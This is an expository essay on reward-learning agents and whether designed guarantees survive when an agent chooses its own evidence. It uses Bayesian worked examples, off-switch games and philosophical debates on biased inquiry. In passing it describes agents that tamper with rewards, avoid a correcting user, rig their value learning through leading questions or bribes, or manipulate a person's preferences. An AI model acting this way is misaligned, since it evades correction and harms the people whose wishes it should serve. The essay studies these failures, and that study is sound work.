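# Do built-in guarantees survive when an agent chooses its own evidence?

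## The question and the three kinds of guarantee

Some artificial agents start work without a fixed goal. Their designers give them a set of goals that a person might have, a probability for each, and ways of finding out more. Researchers write each candidate goal as a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to every way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The set of candidates is the agent's hypothesis space. (The hypotheses can also be possible states of the world, and much of the reasoning is the same.)

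A designer who cannot say exactly what a person wants usually knows something about it. For example, the designer of a cleaning agent knows that a householder does not want a fire. The designer can therefore leave every reward function that favours a fire out of the hypothesis space, and expect that the agent will never come to favour one. A structural guarantee is a property of this sort, which the designer builds into the hypothesis space or the starting probabilities and expects the agent's later beliefs or behaviour to keep.

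The agent also chooses what evidence to look at. It can ask one person rather than another, read one document but not another, or stop inquiring at a convenient moment. Some guarantees hold whatever it looks at, but others fail even when the agent reasons correctly from genuine evidence. Researchers have proposed designs meant to prevent such failures.

### A robot with two possible tasks

Suppose a household robot knows that its owner wants either a clean kitchen or a watered garden today. Before it looks at anything, it gives the kitchen a probability of 0.6 and the garden 0.4. These starting probabilities are its prior.

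A shopping list lies on the table. It includes plant food with probability 0.8 if the owner has the garden in mind, and with probability 0.3 if the owner has the kitchen in mind. The probability of an observation given a hypothesis is called a likelihood. To update, the robot multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it sees plant food on the list, the products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the garden and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the kitchen, which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36. If it sees none, the garden's probability falls to 0.16 and the kitchen's rises to 0.84. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

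A history is the record of the robot's actions and observations in order, such as "read the list, saw plant food, watered the garden". A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward function over complete histories, so the reward can depend on how the robot reached an outcome as well as on the outcome itself.

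That matters because the robot can also knock on the study door and ask. The owner knows the answer and gives it truthfully, but dislikes being interrupted. The job the owner wants is worth 10, the other job is worth 0, and an interruption subtracts 2. A flooded house is worth −20 under either hypothesis.

| Option | Owner wants kitchen | Owner wants garden | Average under the prior | Average after plant food | Average after no plant food |
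|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Water the garden | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Ask, then do the job named | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flood the house | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The last three columns are mixtures, which are averages of the two reward functions weighted by the robot's probabilities. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent that can learn nothing more behaves exactly as if the mixture were its only reward function. If the agent can learn more, its choice of what to learn matters.

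### Orderings, monotonicity and deference

The simplest guarantee is an ordering, in which every candidate reward function ranks some outcome *x* above some outcome *y*. A babysitter on a first evening may not know the family's views on sweets or bedtime, but knows that any parents would prefer a safe child to a lost one. In the robot's case, both reward functions rank flooding the house below every other outcome.

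Monotonicity guarantees that more of some good never lowers the value. For example, more hours of babysitting should never mean less pay. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, state the condition for a score *f* that depends on a protected quantity *z* and other features *x*: *f*(*x*, *z* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, *z* and δ > 0. Ordinary training does not ensure this. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 examples to predict from a student's grades and law-school admission test whether the student would pass the bar exam. For students with a test score of 15, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. A simpler model that they constrained to be monotonic was about as accurate on new cases (94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the network).

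The condition holds only when everything else is fixed. Wang and Gupta show that a model can favour the poorer applicant in every like-for-like comparison and still give poorer applicants lower scores on average, because the groups differ in other ways. Something similar can happen to an agent that learns as it works. Watering a third flower bed may do no harm under every reward function in the agent's space, but its estimate of how well things are going may still drop after the third bed, because it has meanwhile seen evidence that the owner wanted the kitchen cleaned.

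A deference prior is a prior under which letting a human decide has the highest expected value. A new employee who does not know which of two suppliers the manager trusts will let the manager choose, because the manager probably knows and a wrong order is worse than a short delay. The robot likewise does better by asking at first, since asking is worth 8 and acting on its best guess is worth 6. In the off-switch game, the standard model of a machine that can let a person switch it off, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute deference to the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants and its trust that the person chooses well.

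### What a guarantee is about

A designer may want a guarantee to hold for each hypothesis in the space, for the agent's average belief (the mixture), or for what the agent does. It can hold for one of these and fail for another, as the table shows. If the owner wants the kitchen cleaned, the robot does best to clean it at once, and if the owner wants the garden watered, it does best to water it at once. Asking ranks first under neither reward function, but it does under the mixture, because a certain 8 beats a 0.6 chance of 10. The robot therefore defers only because its probability is split between the two tasks, and evidence can change that split. It stops asking as soon as it gives either task a probability above 0.8, and a list without plant food raises one to 0.84.

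The robot also has a reason to read the list. By its own probabilities, it will find plant food there half the time and will still ask, for a value of 8. The other half of the time it will clean the kitchen without asking, for an expected value of 8.4. Reading first is therefore worth 8.2 on average, compared with 8 for asking straight away, provided that reading has no drawback of its own. If the robot's figures are right, the owner gains as well. But a designer who counted on the robot asking every time can no longer do so, and if the 0.3 or the 0.8 was a poor guess, the robot has skipped asking because of a bad estimate.

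An agent's behaviour can also violate a guarantee that its beliefs satisfy. A robot that ranks flooding as the worst outcome may still flood the house by opening a faulty tap that it believes is sound. This can happen even when the agent makes no mistake about the world. Armstrong and colleagues show that some agents that learn their reward function while acting on it will choose one course of action even though every candidate reward function ranks another available one higher.

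### Choosing evidence, forging it, and changing the fact

An agent chooses its evidence when it decides which observations to receive. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers someone who would love to believe that his colleagues like him, and so talks mainly to those most likely to think well of him. What they tell him is real evidence, but anyone who knows how he picked them can allow for the selection, just as a juror who has heard only the prosecution allows for the prosecutor having selected the damaging facts.

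Forging evidence breaks the link between an observation and what it is supposed to show. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated agent that is rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which they compare to taping little pictures over a camera lens.

An agent may also change the fact it is meant to learn. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that accompanies the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, gives the example of a hidden coin whose upward face determines which goal the agent should pursue. The agent can look at the coin or set it to heads. When the fact is a person's preference, the change is harder to judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system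 that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it at the time, will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

For the household robot, reading the list is a choice of evidence, writing "plant food" on it would be forgery, and talking the owner out of caring about the garden would change the fact. These categories are harder to separate in practice. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways in which an agent that learns values from answers could steer those answers: picking whom to ask, waiting until the person is tired, using leading questions, offering bribes, or taking over the channel and feeding itself the answers. The list starts with choice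 of evidence and ends with forgery, with leading questions somewhere between. A useful test is whether the agent accounts for its own actions in its likelihoods. If it knows its question was leading and discounts the answer to match, it has only run a weak experiment. If it treats the answer as though the question were neutral, its model is misspecified, meaning that it is wrong about how the evidence arose.

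An agent can do as much damage by choosing its evidence as by forging it. In another of the simulated worlds that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks over diamonds, and a user corrects the fault whenever the agent passes by. An agent that plans ahead to protect its present goal walks around the user and goes on collecting rocks. It avoids the one observation that would have corrected it, without forging any evidence.

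### How to read a causal influence diagram

Causal influence diagrams help to keep these cases apart. Each one is a graph of a decision problem whose arrows never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the item at the arrow's tail when it makes that decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how much a person should eat. The person's physical activity affects fitness, which is the payoff, but the program receives only a step count, so the dotted arrow into its decision comes from the step count.

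The robot's diagram has five parts:

- a circle for what the owner wants;
- a square for the first decision, whether to read the list;
- a circle for what the robot sees, with solid arrows from the two items above;
- a square for the second decision (clean, water or ask), with dotted arrows from the first decision and from what the robot sees;
- a diamond for the payoff, with solid arrows from what the owner wants and from the second decision.

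The diagram shows the robot's uncertainty by having no dotted arrow from what the owner wants to either square. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a variable as having value of information if adding such an arrow from it to a decision would raise the best expected payoff the agent can reach. An arrow from what the owner wants to the robot's second decision would raise that payoff from 8.2 to 10.

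The diagram also has no arrow from the first decision to what the owner wants, so the robot can learn about the wish but cannot alter it. A model of a robot that can change its owner's mind would add that arrow, and *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes the rigging of a learning process as a causal arrow from the AI to the thing it is supposedly learning about. Forgery is harder to see in the diagram because reading the list and writing on it both act through the same arrow, from the first decision to what the robot sees. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore add a separate node for the way observations depend on the world. A diagram can rule out an incentive, because a missing path proves that one thing cannot influence another, but it cannot establish that an incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible.

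### Three answers, and the disputes between them

One answer is that guarantees survive as long as the agent is learning about a fixed fact. Salow argues that nobody can knowingly set up an inquiry that they expect to push their evidence in a favoured direction, since someone who expects a source to be one-sided has already discounted it. But he allows that a person who cares only about reaching 0.9 confidence in his own popularity can keep asking until he gets there and then stop, which raises his chance of success even where the inquiry is unbiased on average. This bears on the robot because its deference also ends at a confidence threshold.

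The opposing answer is that guarantees fail in the schemes people would actually use. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, even a process as innocent-sounding as "have a prior, update it based on evidence" can let an AI manipulate the result. Such a process is riggable if the agent's policy can shift its expected result. A third group of researchers tries to build in protection, for instance by making the process uninfluenceable, so that it only learns a fact about the environment that the agent cannot affect.

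These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the optimistic argument assumes a fixed fact and the pessimistic one describes systems that lack one. One of the narrower remaining disagreements is whether deference lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine's incentive to defer shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too sure of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

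Another question is whether an assistant defers more to a better-informed human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. However, an assistant that knows nothing beyond what the human knows can always defer without loss.

The last dispute is over whether the hypothesis space contains the truth. The household robot gave zero probability to the owner wanting the laundry done. If that is what the owner wants, the robot will never learn this from a shopping list, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. The likelihoods may also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn from data how a user's feedback relates to the intended reward, because it never observes that reward. The designer has to specify the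 relation in advance, and an agent given the wrong one may ignore a correction it should have followed.

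## The case that guarantees survive: learning about a fixed fact

If the household robot's hypotheses include the truth, its likelihoods are correct, and its actions cannot change what the owner wants today, then it cannot expect any choice of evidence to push its beliefs in a direction it favours. A few lines of algebra prove this for every policy, including that of an agent that badly wants a particular answer.

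### Why the agent's motives cancel

Armstrong and colleagues write μ for an environment, which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to what the agent does, and π for the agent's policy. The probability of a history *h* is a product. Each action contributes a factor that comes from the policy, and each observation contributes a factor that comes from the environment. Collecting the factors gives

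P(*h* | π, μ) = P(*h* | μ) × P(actions in *h* | π),

where P(*h* | μ) is the product of the observation factors alone.

The action factors are the same for every μ. A policy responds only to the history so far, so after a given history it acts in the same way whichever environment it is in. In Bayes' rule this common factor multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

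P(μ | *h*) = P(μ) P(*h* | μ) / Σ P(ν) P(*h* | ν), with the sum running over every environment ν.

For example, suppose a second robot would rather clean the kitchen, so it reads the shopping list only one morning in ten. If it reads the list and sees plant food, its products are 0.1 × 0.32 for the garden and 0.1 × 0.18 for the kitchen. These rescale to 0.64 and 0.36, the same as for a robot that always reads the list.

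The juror has to allow for the prosecutor's selection of facts because the prosecutor has read the whole file, so the selection depends on things the juror has not seen. The robot does not have to allow for its own selection, because it selects using only its own record. Salow discusses a reader who picks a creationist book over a biology textbook, hoping to weaken her belief in evolution. Her reason for choosing the book cancels, but the author's selection of facts that seem to count against evolution does not. She has already discounted for that selection, so if the facts turn out weaker than she expected, the book raises her confidence in evolution.

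### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before it looks, an agent can work out where its beliefs will end up on average. It weights the posterior after each possible history by the probability of that history:

Σ P(*h* | π) P(μ | *h*) = Σ P(μ) P(*h* | π, μ) = P(μ), with both sums running over all complete histories.

The first step multiplies out Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible histories in one environment add up to one. The result does not contain π. The same calculation works from any point partway through a history, so the agent's probability for μ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The result is also called conservation of expected evidence.

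The robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the owner wants the kitchen, and reading the list will move that to 0.84 or 0.36 with equal chances. Suppose the robot favours the kitchen and looks for more evidence only when the list lowers that probability. After seeing plant food on the list, it checks whether the hose is out, which has probability 0.5 if the owner wants the garden and 0.25 if the owner wants the kitchen. If the hose is out (probability 0.41), the kitchen's probability falls to 0.22. If the hose is away (probability 0.59), the kitchen's probability rises to 0.46. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 0.36, so the extra check doesn't raise the kitchen's expected probability.

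An agent also can't expect to raise the probability of a hypothesis by choosing when to stop collecting evidence. Salow considers a coin that is either fair or biased towards heads, and someone who tosses it until heads are ahead. Heads are sure to take the lead eventually, but the result favours bias only if they do so early. Suppose the biased coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. About 82% of the time, heads take the lead within nine tosses and the probability of bias rises, though never above 0.55. In the other 18%, the lead comes later, and the nearly equal numbers of heads and tails over so many tosses lower the probability of bias to 0.32 on average. The average over all cases is still 1/2.

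These averages use the agent's own probabilities. A bystander who knows that the owner wants the kitchen expects the list to lower the robot's probability for the garden from 0.4 to about 0.3 (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.16). The bystander can therefore predict which way reading the list will move the robot's beliefs on average, even though the robot cannot.

### Learning a reward function as learning a fact

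To carry the result over to goals, a designer has to tie the reward function to the environment. A reward-learning process ρ gives a probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h*. This format allows any rule at all, including "adopt whichever goal turned out to be easiest". Armstrong and colleagues therefore introduce a distribution η, which gives probabilities to reward functions in each environment instead of after each history. They call ρ uninfluenceable, for a given prior over environments, if there is some η such that for every *R* and every *h*

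P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*), with the sum running over environments μ.

In other words, the agent only works out which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines how probable each reward function is.

An uninfluenceable process is never riggable. P(*R* | η, μ) does not depend on the history *h*, and P(μ | *h*) averages to P(μ) under every policy π. The expected probability of *R* is therefore Σ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ), which is the same under every policy.

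Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent. If the child is sure that the parents agree, without knowing which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because there is one answer and either parent will reveal it. If the child thinks that the parents might disagree, the same rule is no longer uninfluenceable, because in some environments the answer is not fixed until the child chooses which parent to ask. A designer therefore cannot certify that a learning rule is uninfluenceable without also examining the agent's prior.

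It is unclear whether human preferences are fixed in the way the guarantees require. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a post that set out an earlier version of the definition, one reader suggests that many everyday wants exist before the machine starts work, but that preferences about long-term outcomes probably do not yet exist in enough detail to act on. Another replies that a person's ultimate values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain runs. The owner's wish for a clean kitchen today already exists, but if preferences about the distant future form only through reflection, a machine that takes part in that reflection helps create the fact it is meant to learn.

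### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by accepting free information before it decides. Utility is the numerical value an agent places on an outcome. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected 1931 forerunner of the argument, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

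The reason this works is easier to see when the robot cannot ask. If it must act at once, it cleans the kitchen, for an expected value of 6, the average of 3.6 when the list includes plant food and 8.4 when it does not. If it reads the list first, it can water the garden when the list includes plant food, for 6.4, and clean the kitchen when it does not, for 8.4, which raises its expected value to 7.4. Reading could not have left it with less than 6, because it could always have ignored the list and cleaned the kitchen.

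In general, let *e* stand for the possible results of looking, *k* for the possible states of the world and *a* for the available acts. The theorem follows from

Σₑ maxₐ Σₖ P(*e*, *k*) U(*a*, *k*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ P(*e*, *k*) U(*a*, *k*).

On the left the agent picks the best act for each result, and on the right it picks one act for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each US state does at least as well as imposing a single regime on the whole country, provided everybody lives in exactly one state.

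Skyrms lists the proof's other assumptions. Gathering evidence must not affect the thing the agent cares about. In one film, Costello is told to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, using it up. The agent must also expect to update correctly and to choose well afterwards. For example, a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has no reason to run it.

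The theorem also depends on how the agent values its acts. Under evidential decision theory, an agent values an act partly by what the act indicates about the world. Skyrms applies the theory to Newcomb's problem, in which a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a good predictor foresaw that the chooser would take the closed box alone. An agent who follows the theory takes only the closed box and refuses a free look inside it. She refuses because she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, and knowing in advance that she will take both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

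Good's theorem applies to an agent that is unsure which reward function is right and wants to do well by the right one. The agent that walked around its user and went on collecting rocks does not contradict the theorem, because it judged every future by the reward function it already had, so it could only see a correction as a loss.

### Learning about one's own values

Good kept the agent's values fixed while its beliefs changed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that can pause to work out what it values. They model this as refinement, in which the agent splits a coarse option into finer ones it had not considered. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and neither sees any advantage in sharing it. On reflection, they notice they could share it by giving the fruit, with its seeds, to the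 arborist and the rind to the baker, which suits them both.

The theorem rests on London and Mohseni's Refinement Reflection Principle, under which the value an agent now places on an option equals the value it expects to place on it after reflection. They also assume that the agent is uncertain how reflection will turn out. Suppose an agent values an option at 5 and expects to discover two equally probable versions of it, one worth 7 and the other worth 3. The average is still 5, but after reflection the agent can choose the version worth 7. Under their assumptions, the expected gain from free reflection is therefore strictly positive, whereas Good's theorem allows it to be zero.

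For beliefs about a fixed fact, conservation follows from Bayes' rule, but for values, London and Mohseni have to assume it. If an agent can foresee that reflection, or the person who guides its reflection, will make an option look better than it does now, the agent violates their principle and the theorem does not apply. They also limit the result to reflection that adds precision to commitments the agent already endorses, and set aside experiences that transform a person. A robot that learns its owner's values does not need the extension to values, as long as the owner's wish is one more fact about the world.

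### What the agent can still choose

Conservation fixes the average of the agent's future beliefs but not their spread. Reading the list moves the robot's probability for the kitchen partway towards 1 or 0, and asking the owner moves it all the way. The robot behaves differently in each case, and a ranking of outcomes that depends on its probabilities can change too.

An agent that wants its probability to reach a threshold can choose a source that makes this more likely. Suppose the robot wants to reach a probability of at least 0.8 for the kitchen. If it asks the owner, it succeeds with probability 0.6. It could instead ask a neighbour who always answers "kitchen" when the owner wants the kitchen, but also answers "kitchen" three times in eight when the owner wants the garden. The robot will then hear "kitchen" with probability 0.75, and its posterior after that answer will be exactly 0.8.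 It interprets the neighbour correctly, yet raises its chance of success by choosing a less informative source. No policy can do better than 0.75, because any larger chance of ending at 0.8 or above would push the average posterior above the prior of 0.6.

The agent also decides which questions to leave open. If it never looks for evidence about some part of the owner's wishes, its beliefs about that part stay as they were in the designer's prior. By Good's theorem, the agent has no reason to refuse free evidence, but most evidence takes time to gather, and the agent may be able to consult only one source.

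### When silence counts for nothing

All these results assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition that the agent knows, meaning that exactly one of them will arrive and the agent can tell which. This corresponds to the proviso that everybody lives in exactly one state.

The condition is easy to break. Suppose a hypothesis *H* has a prior of 1/2, and a report arrives if and only if *H* is true. An agent that treats the report as proof and silence as no evidence will end with a probability of 1 or 1/2 for *H*, so its expected posterior is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. It can expect to become more confident of *H* just by signing up for such reports. If it treats silence as evidence, silence lowers the probability of *H* to 0, and the expected posterior returns to 1/2. The same correction works when reports sometimes fail to arrive. If a true *H* produces a report with probability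 0.8, silence should lower the probability of *H* to 1/6, and the expected posterior is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1/2.

In the faulty version, the agent learns "*H*" in one case and "*H* or not *H*" in the other. These overlap, so they do not form a partition. A program that updates only when a message arrives has this fault. Forgetting can have a similar effect. Salow mentions someone who asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten the request.

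### Can a rational person bias her own inquiry?

The agent that ignored silence reasoned badly, but some views of evidence imply that the same pattern can arise without any mistake. According to externalists about evidence, someone who sees a red wall in good light has the fact that it is red as part of her evidence. Someone who sees a white wall under a red light lacks this evidence but cannot tell that she does. Externalists therefore reject what Salow calls the access principle, that a person's evidence always settles what is and is not part of her evidence.

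Salow argues that, if externalists were right, people could reassure themselves in ways that plainly do not work. Suppose a man who wants to believe he is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. On the externalist view, when the man looks at the wall, he gets either proof that he is popular or no evidence at all, just like the agent that ignored silence.

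Another scheme uses an unmarked clock, which the man can read only to within one minute. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the man is popular, and tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54 if he is not. If the hand is at 53, the man learns nothing new. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, one of the two settings that would mean he is unpopular, so he becomes more confident that he is popular.

Another scheme adds a bird call to the wall. If the man is popular, he gets a real red wall and a real bird. If he is not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with a fake. Even then, the real one lets him rule out one of the two cases in which he is unpopular, so his confidence that he is popular rises whatever the truth is. With a prior of 1/2, the schemes compare as follows.

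| Inquiry | Posterior if popular | Posterior if unpopular | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the friend outright | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wall, painted or lit red | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Unmarked clock | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Wall and bird call | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Salow takes the absurdity of these schemes as a reason to accept the access principle. He also shows that, under the usual Bayesian idealizations, if a person knows her future evidence will obey the principle, her possible bodies of evidence form a partition and conservation follows. Conversely, wherever the principle fails, someone could exploit the failure to build a biased inquiry.

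Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, starts from the same conflict but rejects the idea that free information is always worth having. He describes a woman who is 0.99 sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. She gives probability 0.005 to a white sandalwood wall under red light, 0.005 to a red wall of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, and zero to both tricks at once. Then she looks and sniffs, and in every case she becomes more confident that the wall is red sandalwood. If it is, she becomes certain of it. If one sense is deceived, the other still lets her rule out the trick that would have fooled it, and her confidence rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995.

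Now suppose she must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is genuine and a sure payment of 0.9925. By her present probabilities the bet is worth 0.99, so the sure payment is better. After looking, she will prefer the bet whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she should choose before she looks, even though looking is free. Das proves that the same problem arises for anyone whose way of updating is certain to raise her confidence in some claim, when the sure payment is midway between her present confidence and her lowest possible future confidence.

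The example works only if she has ruled out the possibility that both tricks occur together. If she leaves that possibility open, her confidence stays at its starting value when both occur, so she is no longer certain that it will rise. Das notes that looking then does no harm to a person who always knows which option she is choosing.

The clock also shows that conservation is not enough for Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow imagine that all 60 positions are equally likely, and that a bet on an odd number and a bet on an even number each cost 60 cents and pay $1. If the hand points to 53, the viewer can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3 and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so looking is sure to cost her 60 cents. Yet her expected posterior for "odd" is exactly 1/2, because it falls to 1/3 when the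 number is odd and rises to 2/3 when it is even. Good's theorem also needs her future probabilities to be ones that she would trust now, and she knows that these will point the wrong way. (If she gave the true position 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, looking would help her.)

### Replies

Salow holds that looking at the prepared wall tells the man only that it appears red. He already knew it would appear red, so he learns nothing. Das doubts that limiting evidence to appearances solves the problem. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may briefly mistake icy water for hot, so people can be wrong even about their own sensations. Das also asks how an infant who sees a hand for the first time could be confident that a hand is there. If her evidence is only that there appears to be a hand, she must already have given illusions a low prior, before any experience that could justify it.

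Another reply is that the sandalwood case could not arise. According to Das, Kevin Dorst holds that whenever two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one must contain the other. Das finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary perception, because a person whose eyes are misled by the light can still smell normally.

Other philosophers would change the rule for updating. Gallow, in *Updating for Externalists*, treats the threat of deliberate self-delusion as a reason for externalists to give up conditionalization, the standard rule of adopting one's prior probabilities conditional on the evidence. Miriam Schoenfield has studied a rule that has a person update on the fact that she received certain evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. In the case of the missing report, she would update on "no report came", which restores the average of 1/2. Das objects that following this rule can mean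 ignoring what one has learned. When the sandalwood scent is fake, for instance, the woman's probability that the wall is genuine drops to zero, although she has seen that the wall is red and has noticed nothing wrong with it.

Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, concludes that externalists must give up either conditionalization or the idea that the rational rule maximizes expected accuracy. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, tries to avoid this choice by appealing to the fact that two of the main arguments for conditionalization concern plans. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow himself suggests a compromise in which the access principle has exceptions, but a rational person can never suspect that she is one of them. She would then plan every inquiry as if her evidence formed a partition, and could not set out to bias the inquiry.

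A robot with an exact log of its inputs can avoid much of this dispute by updating on "the camera reported red", which it can check against the log, instead of on "the wall is red". Its possible logs form a partition, so conservation holds. The infant's problem remains in another form, because the designer must supply the probability that a white wall produces a red reading, and if that figure is wrong, the robot's model is misspecified. A system that keeps only a rough summary of its inputs may be no better off than the person in front of the unmarked clock. Isaacs and Russell consider agents whose beliefs do not perfectly track any substantial fact in *Updating Without Evidence* (2022), and find that the usual argument for planning to conditionalize covers only some of them.

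## Which orderings survive updating

Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average of an agent's future beliefs, but a designer usually wants a guarantee that holds whatever evidence the agent finds. If the agent is learning about a fixed fact, rankings that all the candidate reward functions share will survive any evidence, but claims about which option comes out best often will not. An agent that starts out more cautious than another can become the less cautious of the two, even though both see the same evidence and update correctly.

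### What averaging keeps

Evidence changes the weights in the agent's mixture of reward functions but cannot add a function that the designer left out, so the agent's valuation is always a mixture of functions from the original space. A property is closed under mixtures if every mixture of functions with that property also has it. If every function in the original space has such a property, then the agent's valuation has it too, whatever the agent has seen.

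Unanimous rankings are closed in this sense. If R(*x*) > R(*y*) for every reward function R in the space, then after any history *h*

Σ P(R | *h*) R(*x*) − Σ P(R | *h*) R(*y*) = Σ P(R | *h*) [R(*x*) − R(*y*)] > 0,

because the right-hand side is an average of positive numbers. The gap cannot fall below the smallest gap in the space either. For the household robot, flooding the house therefore stays at least 20 points behind everything else.

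The same proof covers monotonicity. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that one has an extra watered flower bed. If every reward function assigns the extra bed between 0 and 3 points, so does every mixture of them. Diminishing returns also survive, as do upper and lower limits on an outcome's value, because each is an inequality between sums of values.

The proof doesn't use the likelihoods. An agent that has badly wrong likelihoods, or picks its sources to suit itself, ends up with poor weights, but any set of weights preserves the ranking. The argument also extends from outcomes to policies. If one policy has a lower expected reward than another under every combination of environment and reward function, it has a lower expected reward under every posterior. This requires that the agent's actions cannot affect which reward function is right. The agents that Armstrong and colleagues found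 acting against a unanimous ranking violate that condition. A ranking may also be unanimous only because the designer left out the true reward function.

If the agent can find conclusive evidence, a ranking is sure to survive updating only if every reward function in the prior mixture agrees on it. If the ranking holds under the mixture but one reward function reverses it, evidence that singles out that function will reverse the agent's ranking too. Weaker evidence can be enough, as when plant food on the shopping list led the robot to rate watering the garden above cleaning the kitchen.

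### What averaging loses

A designer can't rule out an option just by making sure that no reward function in the space ranks it first, because the option can still have the highest average value. Suppose two reward functions give the actions *a*, *b* and *c* the values (10, 7, 0) and (0, 7, 10). Neither ranks *b* first. But if the agent considers them equally likely, *a* and *c* are each worth 5 on average and *b* is worth 7. Action *b* has the highest average whenever the agent's probability for the first reward function is between 0.3 and 0.7.

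The constraint that *b* is not best fails because it contains an "or": either *a* beats *b* or *c* beats *b*. Each comparison would survive averaging if it held under both reward functions. Here *a* beats *b* under only one function, *c* beats *b* under only the other, and neither beats *b* under the average. A rule that *b* must never come last fails in the same way. If the values of *a*, *b* and *c* are (10, 2, 0) under one function and (0, 2, 10) under the other, both rank *b* second, but at even odds *b* averages 2 while *a* and *c* each average 5.

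Whether the agent takes *b* depends on the evidence it gathers. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely, and a test would reveal the right one. After the test, it can take the action worth 10. Without the test, its best option is *b*, worth 7. If running the test reduces its reward by less than 3, the agent runs it and takes *a* or *c*, as the designer expected. If the reduction is more than 3, the agent skips the test and takes *b*. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when gathering information does not reduce reward.

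The value of the test also depends on its accuracy. If the test gives the right answer with probability *q* under either reward function, the agent's best option afterwards is worth 10*q* or 7, whichever is larger. A test that is right 70% of the time or less is therefore worth nothing to this agent, which will take *b* even if the test is free.

That may be what the person would want, just as the household robot is right to ask its owner. But a designer who has a separate reason to exclude *b* must remove it from the available actions or supply a single alternative that beats it under every reward function. It is not enough to choose reward functions that each rank some other action first.

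### When a cautious agent becomes the less cautious one

Other guarantees compare two agents' beliefs. A designer who already trusts a reference agent's behaviour might give a new agent a prior that assigns more probability to danger, and expect it to stay at least as cautious as the reference agent. This guarantee needs a definition of "more cautious" that applies to whole sets of probabilities.

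The usual definition is first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose danger comes in levels 1, 2 and 3. One belief dominates another if, for each level, it gives at least as high a probability to danger at that level or above. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, in which every function that never falls as danger rises has at least as high an expected value under the dominating belief. So an agent with the dominating belief expects at least as much benefit from any precaution whose benefit grows with the danger.

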